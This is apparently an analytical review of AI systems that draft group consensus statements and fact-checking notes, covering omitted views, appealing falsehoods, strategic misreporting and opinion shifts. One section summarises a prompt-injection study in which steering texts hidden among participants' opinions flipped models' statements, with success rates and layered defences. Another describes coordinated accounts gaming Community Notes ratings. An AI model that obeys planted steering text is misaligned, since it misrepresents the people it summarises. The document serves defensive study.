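A statement can be specific and still avoid the question. Both sides of the pension debate might accept "People who have done 30 years of manual work should get their pension at 66". This leaves open what should happen to everyone else, and raters who see only this sentence may approve of it without noticing the gap. In fact-checking, the disputed point is usually the correction. A note that mentioned only the Biden administration's plans for credit reports might have pleased Biden's supporters without telling anyone that he couldn't cancel the debt.

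Points can also disappear before selection starts. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)*, language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. The opinions' writers also reported whether they thought their view was a minority one, and every model represented these self-reported minority opinions less well than the rest. The models were not searching for approval, but a model that drops unusual points from a summary will probably drop them from many candidates too. Selection can recover such a point only if at least one draft includes it and the predictor detects that it matters to someone.

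Researchers could measure omission by listing the points in a group's opinions and counting how many appear in the winning draft and in the losing drafts. They should count disputed points separately, because the winning draft could include more points overall but leave out the one that divided the group.

### False claims that both sides like

Approval is a poor check on accuracy when both sides want a claim to be true. People tend to look for errors in claims that hurt their own side, so a false claim that favours one side often loses the other's approval. But a claim such as "The pension age can stay at 66 if the government cuts waste" spares both sides an unpleasant choice, so neither has much reason to check it. Even if the claim is false, a search could favour drafts that include it.

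*Rescuing Counterspeech (2024)* concedes that approval from diverse viewpoints is "not obviously the right approach" to correcting misinformation, but argues that a correction only works if both groups approve of it. That is a good reason to seek approval for an accurate note, but approval doesn't show that a note is accurate, and an error that both groups accept could mislead both.

Group statements have even less protection against factual errors than fact-checking notes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts and may repeat its users' mistakes. They note that citizens' assemblies face the same risk and reduce it by hearing from experts, which their virtual assembly did not do. Bakker and colleagues reviewed some of their model's statements by hand and found them broadly accurate, but give no error rate.

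Agreement among simulated people can't replace a check on the facts. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), language models replayed the discussions of 100 human groups on the Wason task, a logic puzzle with a right answer. Each model started from one participant's initial answer. The simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not track accuracy. These figures don't carry over directly to a simulated jury, because its jurors rate a note without talking to each other. But the jury's predictor was trained on whether people found notes helpful, not on whether the notes were true.

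Fact-checkers could test how selection affects accuracy by grading winning statements and random drafts from the same pools without knowing which were which. If the winners contained more errors, the search would be favouring mistakes that people find appealing.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics think that even an accurate, specific statement that everyone accepts would be the wrong goal. Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people deliberating together need to explore their conflicting values. He worries that the Habermas Machine finds compromise wording that leaves the conflict unaddressed and creates an illusion of consensus. He also notes that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants gained respect for their opponents.

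*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs (2026)* reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion and did not want deliberation to be structured towards it. Critics in this debate also want participants to be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them, and an approval rating doesn't measure whether they can.

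Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement", even if they don't share every view in it. In the pension example, such a statement might be "We agree that manual workers should get their pension at 66, but we disagree about whether the age should rise to 68 for everyone else". This keeps the conflict visible and narrows the next debate to one question. It would be more useful to a parliament than the empty draft, and more honest than the sentence about manual workers alone.

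That is a good answer when the search produces statements of this kind, but the Habermas Machine's standard task is to write a consensus statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that designers could change the prompt to bring out disagreement instead. They would also need to change what they measure, because participants rated how much they agreed with each statement, and someone who opposes a higher pension age can fully agree that the group is divided about it. A high rating might therefore mean that people share a position, or only that they think the statement describes their dispute accurately.

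The ambiguity score has the opposite problem. It would penalise the honest account of the pension dispute, however clear the wording, because that account doesn't settle which laws would fit it. Some of the ambiguous winners in Dong and colleagues' data may have been accounts like this, and people may have rated them "slightly agree" because they contained little to support strongly.

It would help with both problems to ask people whether they support what the statement proposes and, separately, whether it describes their own view fairly. A search could then reject statements that misdescribe anyone and choose among the rest by how much support their proposals have. This would not answer Sætra's point about respect, because the participants never spoke to each other. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale (2026)* likewise argues for judging these systems by the quality of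 deliberation, not by user satisfaction. The objection matters less for a fact-checking note, because its readers need a correction they will believe and don't have to reach a decision together.

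## Misreported opinions and coordinated ratings

Participants in most of these experiments had little reason to lie, because nothing depended on the result. People may try to influence the search by misreporting their opinions, ratings or rankings if a statement will affect their pension or a note will embarrass their party. On Community Notes, they can also shape their rating history, which the system uses to infer their viewpoint.

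### Exaggerated ratings and strategic rankings

Suppose five people rate two statements on a seven-point scale, and the group adopts the one with the higher mean. Statement A gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 3, and statement B gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6, so A wins 5.4 to 5.2. If the fifth person reports 1 for A and 7 for B, B wins 5.4 to 5.0. By lying, the fifth person gets a statement they really rate 6 instead of one they rate 3, and the other four each get one they rate 5 instead of 6.

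The others can retaliate. If everyone gives 7 to the statement they prefer and 1 to the other, A wins by 5.8 to 2.2. But the ratings then no longer show how strongly anyone feels, and the mean depends only on how many people prefer each statement.

Rules that protect unhappy members are easier to exploit. Under the product rule, A narrowly wins if everyone rates honestly (3,888 to 3,750), but the fifth person can make B win by lowering their rating of A from 3 to 2. Under the minimum rule, B wins if everyone rates honestly, because its lowest rating is 5 and A's is 3, but any one of the other four can make A win by giving B a 1.

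Rankings remove the opportunity in this example because the fifth person already ranks A last and cannot push it lower, so A wins by four votes to one. With three or more statements, though, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that this is true of every rule that doesn't use chance, accepts every possible ranking and can choose at least three different winners, unless the rule always follows one particular voter.

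Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings under the Schulze method. In the earlier example of a cycle, four members ranked the statements A, B, C, three ranked them B, C, A, and two ranked them C, A, B, and A won. If the three who like B best report C, B, A instead, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4 and wins. Those three prefer C to A, so they are better off. But this works only if all three do it, and they need a good idea of how the others will vote. Members of a Habermas Machine group don't talk to each other, so a plan like this would be hard to carry out.

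### Exaggerating in a paragraph

In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, members can influence their predicted rankings only through the wording of their opinions. They write those opinions before any candidate statements exist, and have to guess how a model will respond to them.

Overstating an opinion can reduce a person's influence. Someone might want the pension age to stay at 66 but be able to live with 68 if manual workers were exempt. If this person writes that any rise is unacceptable, the writing model may offer more concessions, but the predictor may also predict that they would reject every draft that mentions 68. Its ranking of those drafts for this person would then be close to arbitrary, and they would lose their influence over whether the exemption survives. Strong language also helps a person less than a rating of 1 does under the mean rule, because the machine counts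 only rankings.

This uncertainty is only a weak defence. People who use the same system repeatedly can learn what works, and a determined participant could test wordings privately on a similar model. It also doesn't help people who write honestly but emphatically, because the predictor may treat them the same way as people who exaggerate.

Exaggeration distorts a consensus less when both sides do it. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people who know that a platform will merge their reported opinions into a consensus. The resulting distortion is the covariance between people's opinions and their scope to manipulate the outcome, so it is zero if the two are unrelated and grows if people on one side have more scope. The opinions in this model are numbers, so the result is only a rough guide to what happens with paragraphs.

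*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) describes a method meant to make honesty the best policy for writers of web pages that a language model summarises. The method records each source's stance on a series of claims and scores the source by *peer prediction*, which rewards reports that agree with other sources in an informative way. Sources with higher scores are more likely to be included in the summary. If the chance of inclusion rises linearly with the score, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the other sources do. With a simple cut-off score, this guarantee holds only when there are many claims.

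This approach suits facts better than opinions. If nine sources give one date for an event and a tenth gives another, the tenth is probably wrong. But someone who doesn't want a higher pension age may be sincere even if the other nine members of the group want one. A mechanism that dropped people for not matching the others would remove the dissenters whose views are most needed in a search for common ground.

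### Text aimed at the model

A participant can also submit, instead of an opinion, a message meant to make the model abandon its task and argue for one side. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested it on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, covering 62 yes-or-no policy questions. He replaced one person's opinion in each group with a steering text and had seven small language models write a consensus statement with and without the replacement. Another model classified each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. He kept only the cases in which the original statement matched the majority view, which left 35,521 pairs of statements.

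Texts meant to win support for a proposal turned 79.2% of the ambiguous statements and 58% of the opposing ones into statements of agreement. Texts meant to criticise a proposal turned 49.2% of the ambiguous statements and 35.3% of the supportive ones into statements of disagreement. Blunt instructions and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. For nearly all models, the texts also worked better when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

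These rates overstate what the steering text adds to an ordinary opinion. In a group with two supporters, two opponents and one undecided member, an opponent who sincerely changed sides would create a supportive majority, and the statement should change too. Changes in the majority can't fully explain the rates, because a group that opposed a proposal by four to one would still oppose it by three to two after one member switched. A better comparison would replace the same opinion with an honest one that takes the attacker's side.

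Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often, under attack, the model's statements departed from the expected position.

| Defence | Misaligned statements |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and deletes steering texts | 47.7% |
| Also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Also trains the writer to count the stances before writing | 20.2% |

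After the first step, nearly half of the statements were still wrong, even though the detector caught 99.3% of the steering texts and flagged no genuine opinions. Steering texts can't have caused most of those errors, because the model never saw the ones the detector caught. A more likely cause is that a small model is bad at working out what the majority of a group thinks, which would also explain why training it to count helped most. Some of the original 57.9% probably has the same cause.

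The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The detector would probably do worse in real use, since attackers can study any published detector and write texts that get past it. The training also rewards the model for following the majority, which is a drawback in a bridging search. A group that opposes a proposal by three to two might still agree on a version with conditions, but this training gives the model less reward for finding one.

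Each model in these tests wrote a single statement, so none of the tests included a search. A search offers some protection at the selection stage. The Habermas Machine's predictor reads one person's opinion at a time, so a steering text can corrupt only its author's predicted ranking, and the other members' predicted rankings still count against a slanted draft. But the writing model reads everyone's opinions together, so one steering text could slant all 16 drafts, and then no vote could select an unslanted one.

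Designers could avoid this by leaving each member out of some of the prompts. With five members and 16 drafts, they could leave each person out of three drafts and include everyone in the remaining one. If one member were an attacker, three drafts would then be free of that person's text. However, Bakker and colleagues found lower agreement among people whose opinions the model hadn't seen, so most drafts would suit the group slightly less well.

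### How few raters can change a verdict on X

Someone who controls several accounts on Community Notes can manipulate its ratings without fooling a language model. They can give the accounts different rating histories, so that the accounts appear to belong to people who usually disagree, and then use them all to approve the same note.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus*, using simulations on real Community Notes data. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. They added 100 simulated accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, and the core formula placed these accounts across most of the usual range of viewpoints. They then calculated how many extra ratings would lift recent notes over the 0.40 threshold for display. Fewer than ten were enough for 27.2% of notes below the threshold and for 7.0% of notes scoring below the median of 0.24. The paper's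 headline figure for below-median notes is 10.7%, but it assumes more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts achieved. This method could not lift any note that the formula would label "not helpful".

Coordinated raters can most easily promote notes that score just below the threshold for display. The search's notes averaged 0.32 in De and colleagues' survey, so a few coordinated ratings could get many of them displayed. Raters can also coordinate to remove notes that are already on display.

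Selvam and colleagues show that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose nine raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all find a note helpful. With the baseline and rater terms set to zero and the 2022 penalties applied to every rating, the note scores about 0.42. If a tenth rater, at −1, then rejects the note, its score rises to about 0.68. Before the tenth rating, the formula attributed much of the approval to political sympathy. If that were right, a rater further out on the same side should have liked the note even more. Because the tenth rater rejected it, the formula attributes more of the approval to the note itself.

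A fairly small share of raters can also block a note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters rejected every helpful note that leaned a certain way and rated other notes honestly. When they made up about 20% of all raters, almost none of the helpful notes they targeted were displayed, while other notes were unaffected. With more polarised raters, or raters who mostly judged notes from one side, as few as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes.

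The filter that drops raters who often disagree with the verdicts works only while bad raters are rare. In simulations where bad raters rejected helpful notes of every kind, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of all raters. By then they were changing the verdicts, so their own ratings looked accurate.

X's data for June 2025 include about 1.15 million raters, so even 5% of them would be nearly 58,000. Truong and colleagues spread the bad raters across the whole system, but a real group can concentrate on the few notes it cares about. That is why Selvam and colleagues find that a handful of ratings can decide the outcome for a single note.

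Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes an apparent real case, in which five accounts worked together during the 2024 British election to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservatives. The accounts rejected 97% of the corrective notes on these posts and often wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the corrective notes lost their helpful status. This fits the simulations, but other people also rated these notes, and some of the group's objections were correct, so the five accounts may not have caused every loss of status.

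A few raters can also have a lot of influence without coordinating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters. About 3% of displayed notes (4,587 of 152,565) lost their helpful status. These ten people may be keen volunteers, but anyone who took over their accounts would have considerable power over which notes are displayed.

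### Defences against coordinated raters

X requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the spectrum before it displays a note. This does little against accounts that have built up rating histories on opposite sides, because they can supply approval from both. Another check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that depend on them. It also helps against an attacker who repeatedly uses the same accounts.

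X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. Social Media Today reports that X has extended this check to coordination between note writers and raters. Unusually correlated ratings no longer help a note earn helpful status. X describes the check as covering attempts to promote notes, but does not mention groups that vote them down, as the five British accounts did. Any such check also risks penalising honest people who happen to share views and interests.

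Selvam and colleagues propose a different defence, which X has adopted. Attackers need to choose which notes they rate, so X now calculates a second score using only ratings that it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. The researchers estimate that buying ten accounts and their ratings to attack one note would cost about $30. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000.

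That would deter a casual troublemaker but not a well-funded campaign. The estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from a test against real attackers. The defence also needs enough people to answer X's requests, because a score based on only some of a note's ratings is noisier.

### When the predictor learns from bad ratings

A bridging search that uses past ratings is affected by any manipulation of those ratings, though a small attack would hardly matter. Ten accounts with 100 ratings each would supply less than 0.05% of the ratings behind De and colleagues' predictor. If the program drew a simulated jury of 100 at random from a million raters, the chance of including any of the ten would be about one in a thousand. Nobody can volunteer for a simulated jury, and the same is true of the ratings X requests.

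A larger group could do lasting damage, because what the network learns from dishonest raters also affects its predictions for honest people with a similar leniency and viewpoint. Suppose honest people at one point on the spectrum approve of 60% of notes that cite one newspaper and 58% of similar notes that cite another. A coordinated group supplies a tenth of the ratings from that point and rejects every note that cites the first newspaper, but rates other notes honestly. The network would learn an approval rate of 54% for notes that cite the first newspaper and 58% for those that cite the second.

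The search would then favour candidates that cite the second newspaper, including on posts the group has never seen. Even after the accounts were banned, this would continue until someone retrained the network without their ratings. A group that rejected all notes about a politician equally would have less effect on which candidate wins, because it would lower every candidate's score by a similar amount. But it could push the winner's predicted score below the level the program requires to submit a note.

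Ordinary partisanship can have a similar effect. Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are also the most polarised. If every rating counts equally in training, the network therefore learns mostly from committed partisans. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one person's activity counts in the Community Notes algorithm, and the same limit would make sense in training. Developers could also leave out ratings that X has flagged as coordinated, and test the predictor on ratings that X requested. A large gap between its accuracy on the requested ratings and on the rest would be a warning sign.

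The damage could spread further if developers also used the predictor to train the model that writes the notes, as Li, De and colleagues propose in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). A false preference would then shape every draft, so generating more drafts would not help. Contributors could still reject the results, because Li and colleagues want only people to decide which notes the public sees. It is therefore important to know that the contributors are real, and the researchers recommend checking that each account belongs to a different person and limiting any one account's influence.

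The predictors for group statements have been safer so far, because they learned from paid participants who had no stake in how the system would treat later groups. That would change if a council or government retrained its system on users' rankings, because a campaign group that took part in many sessions could then influence the predictions for sessions it never joined.

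## How reading the chosen statement changes opinions

Group members shape a statement by writing opinions and critiques, and the finished statement may then change their opinions. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues asked participants in the Habermas Machine experiments to rate a position, such as "Taxes are too high", at the start and end of a session. In between, each group worked through three questions in about an hour.

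### How far groups moved

The researchers summarised each group's ratings as its *group agreement*, the gap between the percentage of members who agree with the position and the percentage who disagree. Slight agreement counts the same as strong agreement. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, whether the majority agrees or disagrees, and one that splits three to two scores 20.

Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of participants. When one member of a group of five switches from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points amounts to a net one switch in every five discussions, or about four people in 100. The share of unanimous groups still rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, and rose similarly in the other two, presumably because many groups were only one member short of unanimity.

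In a survey after each question, participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of cases, hadn't changed in 60.3%, and had moved in some other way in 4.6%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Even if that includes every case where they didn't report "no change", in at least 26.9% of all cases they preferred the group statement without having changed their minds. The statement therefore appealed to people partly because it expressed their existing views better than they had.

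### Which way they moved

Members started on different sides in 77% of the discussions. The initial majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions, depending on the set of participants, and the initial minority gained supporters in 20% to 26%. Overall, ratings moved towards the majority's position.

Opinions could move towards the majority even though the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their numbers warranted. A statement that gives the minority about a third of the weight will usually still lean towards the majority, so anyone who adopts its position counts as a new supporter of the majority.

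Some of the movement in both directions is probably noise, since a person near the middle may tick a different box an hour later. Noise can also make a majority seem to grow. If all five members really agree but one ticks the wrong side at first, the group appears to move from a four-to-one split to unanimous agreement. The main article doesn't give the same counts for people who read no group statement, so it's hard to tell how much of the majority's advantage is real.

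All groups in the virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, so its results show which way opinions moved on particular issues. Its 200 members met for three weekly sessions in April and May 2023. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence of a shared shift on five questions. The table gives the percentage of members who agreed with each position.

| Position | Before | After |
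|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The changes in ratings on prisons and asylum are very unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for nine tests. The changes on the other three passed only the usual 5% threshold, which is weak evidence across nine tests. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings on that question could easily be due to chance. Views on Brexit didn't change, as one might expect after seven years of argument.

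### What the comparison group rules out

Asking people the same question twice can change their answers. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large online deliberations in which some people answered the surveys without joining the discussions. Opinions in these survey-only groups consistently converged. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants discussed a policy in groups, and some of them first reflected on it with an AI's guidance. By the end, opinions had shifted by almost the same amount in all three arms of the experiment (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79), and the AI had only made more of the shift happen before the discussion.

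Tessler and colleagues therefore recruited another 372 people, in 75 groups, who read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement. Their group agreement changed by −0.5 points (95% confidence interval roughly −2.6 to 1.6). It is therefore unlikely that answering repeated questions or reading other people's opinions caused the eight-point rise in the main experiments.

The two conditions differed in more than the group statement, though. People in the comparison group didn't write critiques, and explaining a view can change it. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports that an AI moderated extreme views on one gun regulation by asking people to set out arguments for their position, with no group statement involved. The comparison group also had less to read. They read four other members' opinions, which averaged 65 words each, or about 260 words in total. People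 in the other condition read eight group statements, four before the critiques and four after, which would total about 1,000 words if they were as long as the machine's statements in the contest with human mediators.

That contest suggests neither difference explains the result. It had no critique round, and members read only two statements per question, about 230 words in total. Yet Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the discussions where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. *Habermas Machine* likewise reports that the two kinds of mediator raised group agreement by about the same amount. A person writing one draft seems able to produce the effect, so searching 16 drafts is probably not essential.

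This is weak evidence against a role for selection, because every group read both statements. The losing statement may also have influenced people, and discussions that the human won may differ from the others in ways that affect convergence. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

The ablation experiment, which ran the machine with and without the simulated election, can't settle the question either. Each participant read statements from all four versions side by side and had only one final opinion, so there is no way to divide the change in opinion among the versions.

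To test whether selecting the statement contributes to the change in opinions, researchers would have to show some groups only the winning statement and others only a random draft from the same pool. The standard error for the first set of participants implies that the change in group agreement has a standard deviation of about 32 points across discussions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, half of the observed rise, researchers would therefore need about 1,000 discussions in each condition. With groups of five and three questions per group, that is about 1,700 people per condition, as many as in all three main sets combined.

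### Could slanted statements explain the shifts?

A mediator can move opinion by writing statements that favour one side. Tessler and colleagues ran two tests for this, both using their line from "disagree" to "agree". For each group, they calculated the share of its statements that fell on one side of the group's median opinion, and checked whether groups with a larger share moved further toward that side.

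In the main experiments, comparing the share of statements on the majority's side with movement towards the majority gave a coefficient of 0.058 (standard error 0.07). In the assembly, comparing the share of statements on the "agree" side with the proportion of members who changed their view to agreement gave 0.11 (standard error 0.07). Neither result differs reliably from zero.

But the tests could have missed quite large effects. The 95% interval for the second coefficient runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. If all of a group's statements had leaned towards agreement instead of half, the best estimate is that another 5 or 6% of its members would have come to agree, and the data are compatible with up to 13%. Support for reducing the prison population rose by 15 points and support for easier asylum entry by 12, so a strong slant could account for most of either shift. If the true coefficient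 were 0.11, a test of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

The interval for the first coefficient is about −0.08 to 0.20. Tessler and colleagues conclude from this test that any movement towards the majority came from the content of the statements, not from mere exposure to the majority's view. The lack of a clear correlation can't establish that, particularly as the article doesn't give the units needed to tell how much movement a coefficient of 0.20 represents.

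Noise in the measure of slant adds to the problem by pulling both coefficients towards zero. The line captures only 41% of the variation in people's stated views. If the measure of slant is equally unreliable, a true coefficient of 0.27 would appear as 0.11. The tests also treat a statement just past the median the same as one far beyond it.

A slant that every group's statements share is harder still to detect, because both tests look for differences between groups. If the model made every group's statement on prisons equally sympathetic to reform, the tests would have nothing to correlate, but opinion could still move in every group. The shifts in the assembly are slightly reassuring. Four of the five positions that gained support are more common on the left, but a general left-wing slant wouldn't explain why support for encouraging national pride rose by 15 points.

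The article's summary nevertheless states that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. A fairer summary would be that the researchers found no sign of bias in tests that could detect only a large effect. In a more powerful experiment, researchers could deliberately slant versions of a group's statement toward each side, assign groups at random to read one, and measure how far opinions move in the direction of the slant.

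### Learning, conformity and persuasion

Even if the statements were perfectly balanced, people could have moved for several reasons, some more welcome than others.

People may change their opinions because they learn something from the statement. A member who wants longer prison sentences may read that short sentences often lead to people losing their jobs, and reconsider. If so, the change should depend on the facts and reasons in the statement, and should last at least as long as people remember them. *Just the Facts* (2026) shows that information can account for most of the effect of a conversation with an AI. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the AI provide facts and counterarguments, people's belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points. When they took away the facts, it fell by only 3.8 points.

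However, the comparison group read many of the same reasons in other members' opinions and didn't converge. Learning can explain the main result only if people learn more from a group statement than from the opinions behind it. This is possible because outside raters found the machine's statements clear and informative, and a well-ordered paragraph may be easier to learn from than four hurried ones. What people learn may also be false, because the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and with as strong a feeling of having learned a lot.

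People may also change their opinions to conform. A dissenter who reads a text presented as the group's view may infer that the others have reached agreement, and go along with them without finding any argument convincing. In that case, a bare summary such as "Your group supports shorter sentences" should change opinions nearly as much as the full statement, and the change should shrink once people are among others with different views. The drift towards majorities fits this explanation, as does Tessler and colleagues' further finding that participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly ended up closer to where the rest of their group had started. But people who liked the statement may have been easier to convince for other reasons.

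Members of the comparison group could also see everyone's opinions, which counts against the simplest version of this account. But they saw those opinions separately, without a statement presented as the view of the whole group.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues offer a way to look for conformity by checking whether people's ratings change order. Suppose five people rate a policy 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the ratings become 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and the order stays the same. If people respond differently to the arguments, their ratings might instead become 7, 8, 5, 4 and 6, with the strongest opponent now more favourable than two of the others. The spread of opinion is the same in both cases, but the unchanged order looks like drift towards the middle, while the changed order looks more like reconsideration.

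*Kendall's rank correlation* distinguishes the two cases. It is the number of pairs of people who kept their order minus the number who swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. In the first case all ten pairs keep their order, which gives 1. In the second, seven keep it and three swap, which gives 0.4. In the two online deliberations, which together covered 32 countries, people who joined discussions changed order more than the survey-only groups on 97% of the questions in one and 93% in the other. Their opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others.

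Nobody seems to have published this calculation for the Habermas Machine, although its data are public. Random changes in people's answers also reduce the correlation, so the result would mean little without the same figure for the comparison group. If opinions in the groups that read statements converged more than those in the comparison group, and also kept more of their original order, that would suggest conformity.

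The explanation most specific to a search is that the chosen statement persuades its readers. The search selects the draft with the widest predicted appeal, and an appealing text may win people over to whatever position it contains. If so, chosen statements should change opinions more than random drafts do, affect readers outside the group as well, and sway readers even where they depart from the group's own opinions. No one has to intend this persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when the AI had no instruction to persuade.

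A text may persuade more when its source seems neutral, and participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, in a letter summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, suggest that people may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood the design choices behind it, such as how it was tuned and how it ranks statements. Experiments described by Stanford Graduate School of Business in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* give some support to the idea that the source matters, since people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought an AI had written it.

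It's less clear whether a warning would help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade, and estimated that it reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues studied. But in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. An accurate notice for a group statement would also need different wording, because the machine is used to produce text that people will approve and isn't instructed to change anyone's mind.

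Persuasion may not explain much of the change in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's persuasive effect rose with the number of checkable claims it made, which averaged about 37 per conversation. A 126-word group statement has room for only a few, and some of those will support the other side.

### Larger and smaller effects, and how long they last

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, that version had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

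The Habermas Machine's average effect, about four people in 100 joining the larger side, falls between the two. Some groups moved more than this, but groups that shifted in opposite directions on a question partly cancel out in the average. The assembly's shifts of 5 to 15 points on particular issues are closer to the effect of the openly persuasive conversation. But the assembly had no comparison group, and those figures cover only the five questions on which opinions moved, so they make the effect look larger than results for all nine would.

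Tessler and colleagues took their final ratings at the end of each session, so they could not tell whether any changes in opinion lasted until the next day. The assembly met three times, and repeating the first week's questions in the third week would have given a two-week follow-up with almost no extra work.

Evidence from persuasive conversations suggests that much of the change would fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If the rise in group agreement faded at the same rate, about one of its eight points would remain. It might last longer, because people helped to write the group statements and may remember them better than a stranger's arguments, or fade faster if part of the change was a wish to go along with the group.

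*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that political conversations with an AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. But a general loss of confidence can't explain the Habermas Machine's results. In a group of five split four to one, group agreement falls by 20 points for each majority member who retreats to neutral and rises by 20 if the lone dissenter does. If all five were equally likely to retreat, group agreement would usually fall.

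No independent team appears to have repeated the before-and-after measurements. The assembly reproduced the rise in group agreement with a more representative sample, but the same researchers ran it with the same model, again in the UK. A city that wanted to use such statements in a real decision could collect better evidence by asking residents for their views a month after they read a statement, and comparing those views with the views of residents who had read only each other's opinions.

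## Fact-checking notes written by AI on X

On X, unlike in the experiments on group statements, people's ratings determine which AI-written texts the public sees. According to Social Media Today, X announced in July 2025 that developers could run automated accounts that write Community Notes. It accepted the first on 2 September. These accounts can only propose notes, which are marked as AI-written and which contributors rate like any others.

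According to Miller and colleagues, a new account must first pass three automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for abuse. For the third check, X scores the notes with ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on Community Notes records to predict whether contributors will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that earned helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. This is a low bar, since 80% of notes with helpful status score above the first threshold and only 5% score below the second.

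Human verdicts then determine how many notes the account may submit. X subtracts the account's "not helpful" verdicts from its "helpful" ones and divides the result by its number of recent notes. An account that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% may submit 500, so developers have a strong reason to predict whether a note will be approved before they submit it.

### Which writers search

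X accepts only one note per post from each account, so a developer with several drafts has to choose among them before anyone rates them. A service documented in X's *Evaluate Community Notes* can help by taking a draft and the post's ID and returning the draft's ClaimOpinion score. The score is a crude predictor of ratings, because the service takes no information about individual raters and can't show that one camp would reject a draft. Agreement across camps affects the score only because ClaimOpinion's training data included the bridging algorithm's verdicts.

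The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to X's own Community Notes team and does search. It generates up to three drafts with each of two versions of the language model Grok, and a classifier called ClaimOpinion chooses among them. This is a small search. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of three drafts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

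The Community Writer is much more selective when it decides whether to submit a note at all. One program predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Others check the chosen draft's sources, compare it with recent failures and predict whether contributors will find it helpful. In June 2026, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts in its largest feed and submitted notes on 11.7% of them. If it had kept the top 11.7% on one normally distributed score, the notes it kept would have averaged 1.68 standard deviations above the mean.

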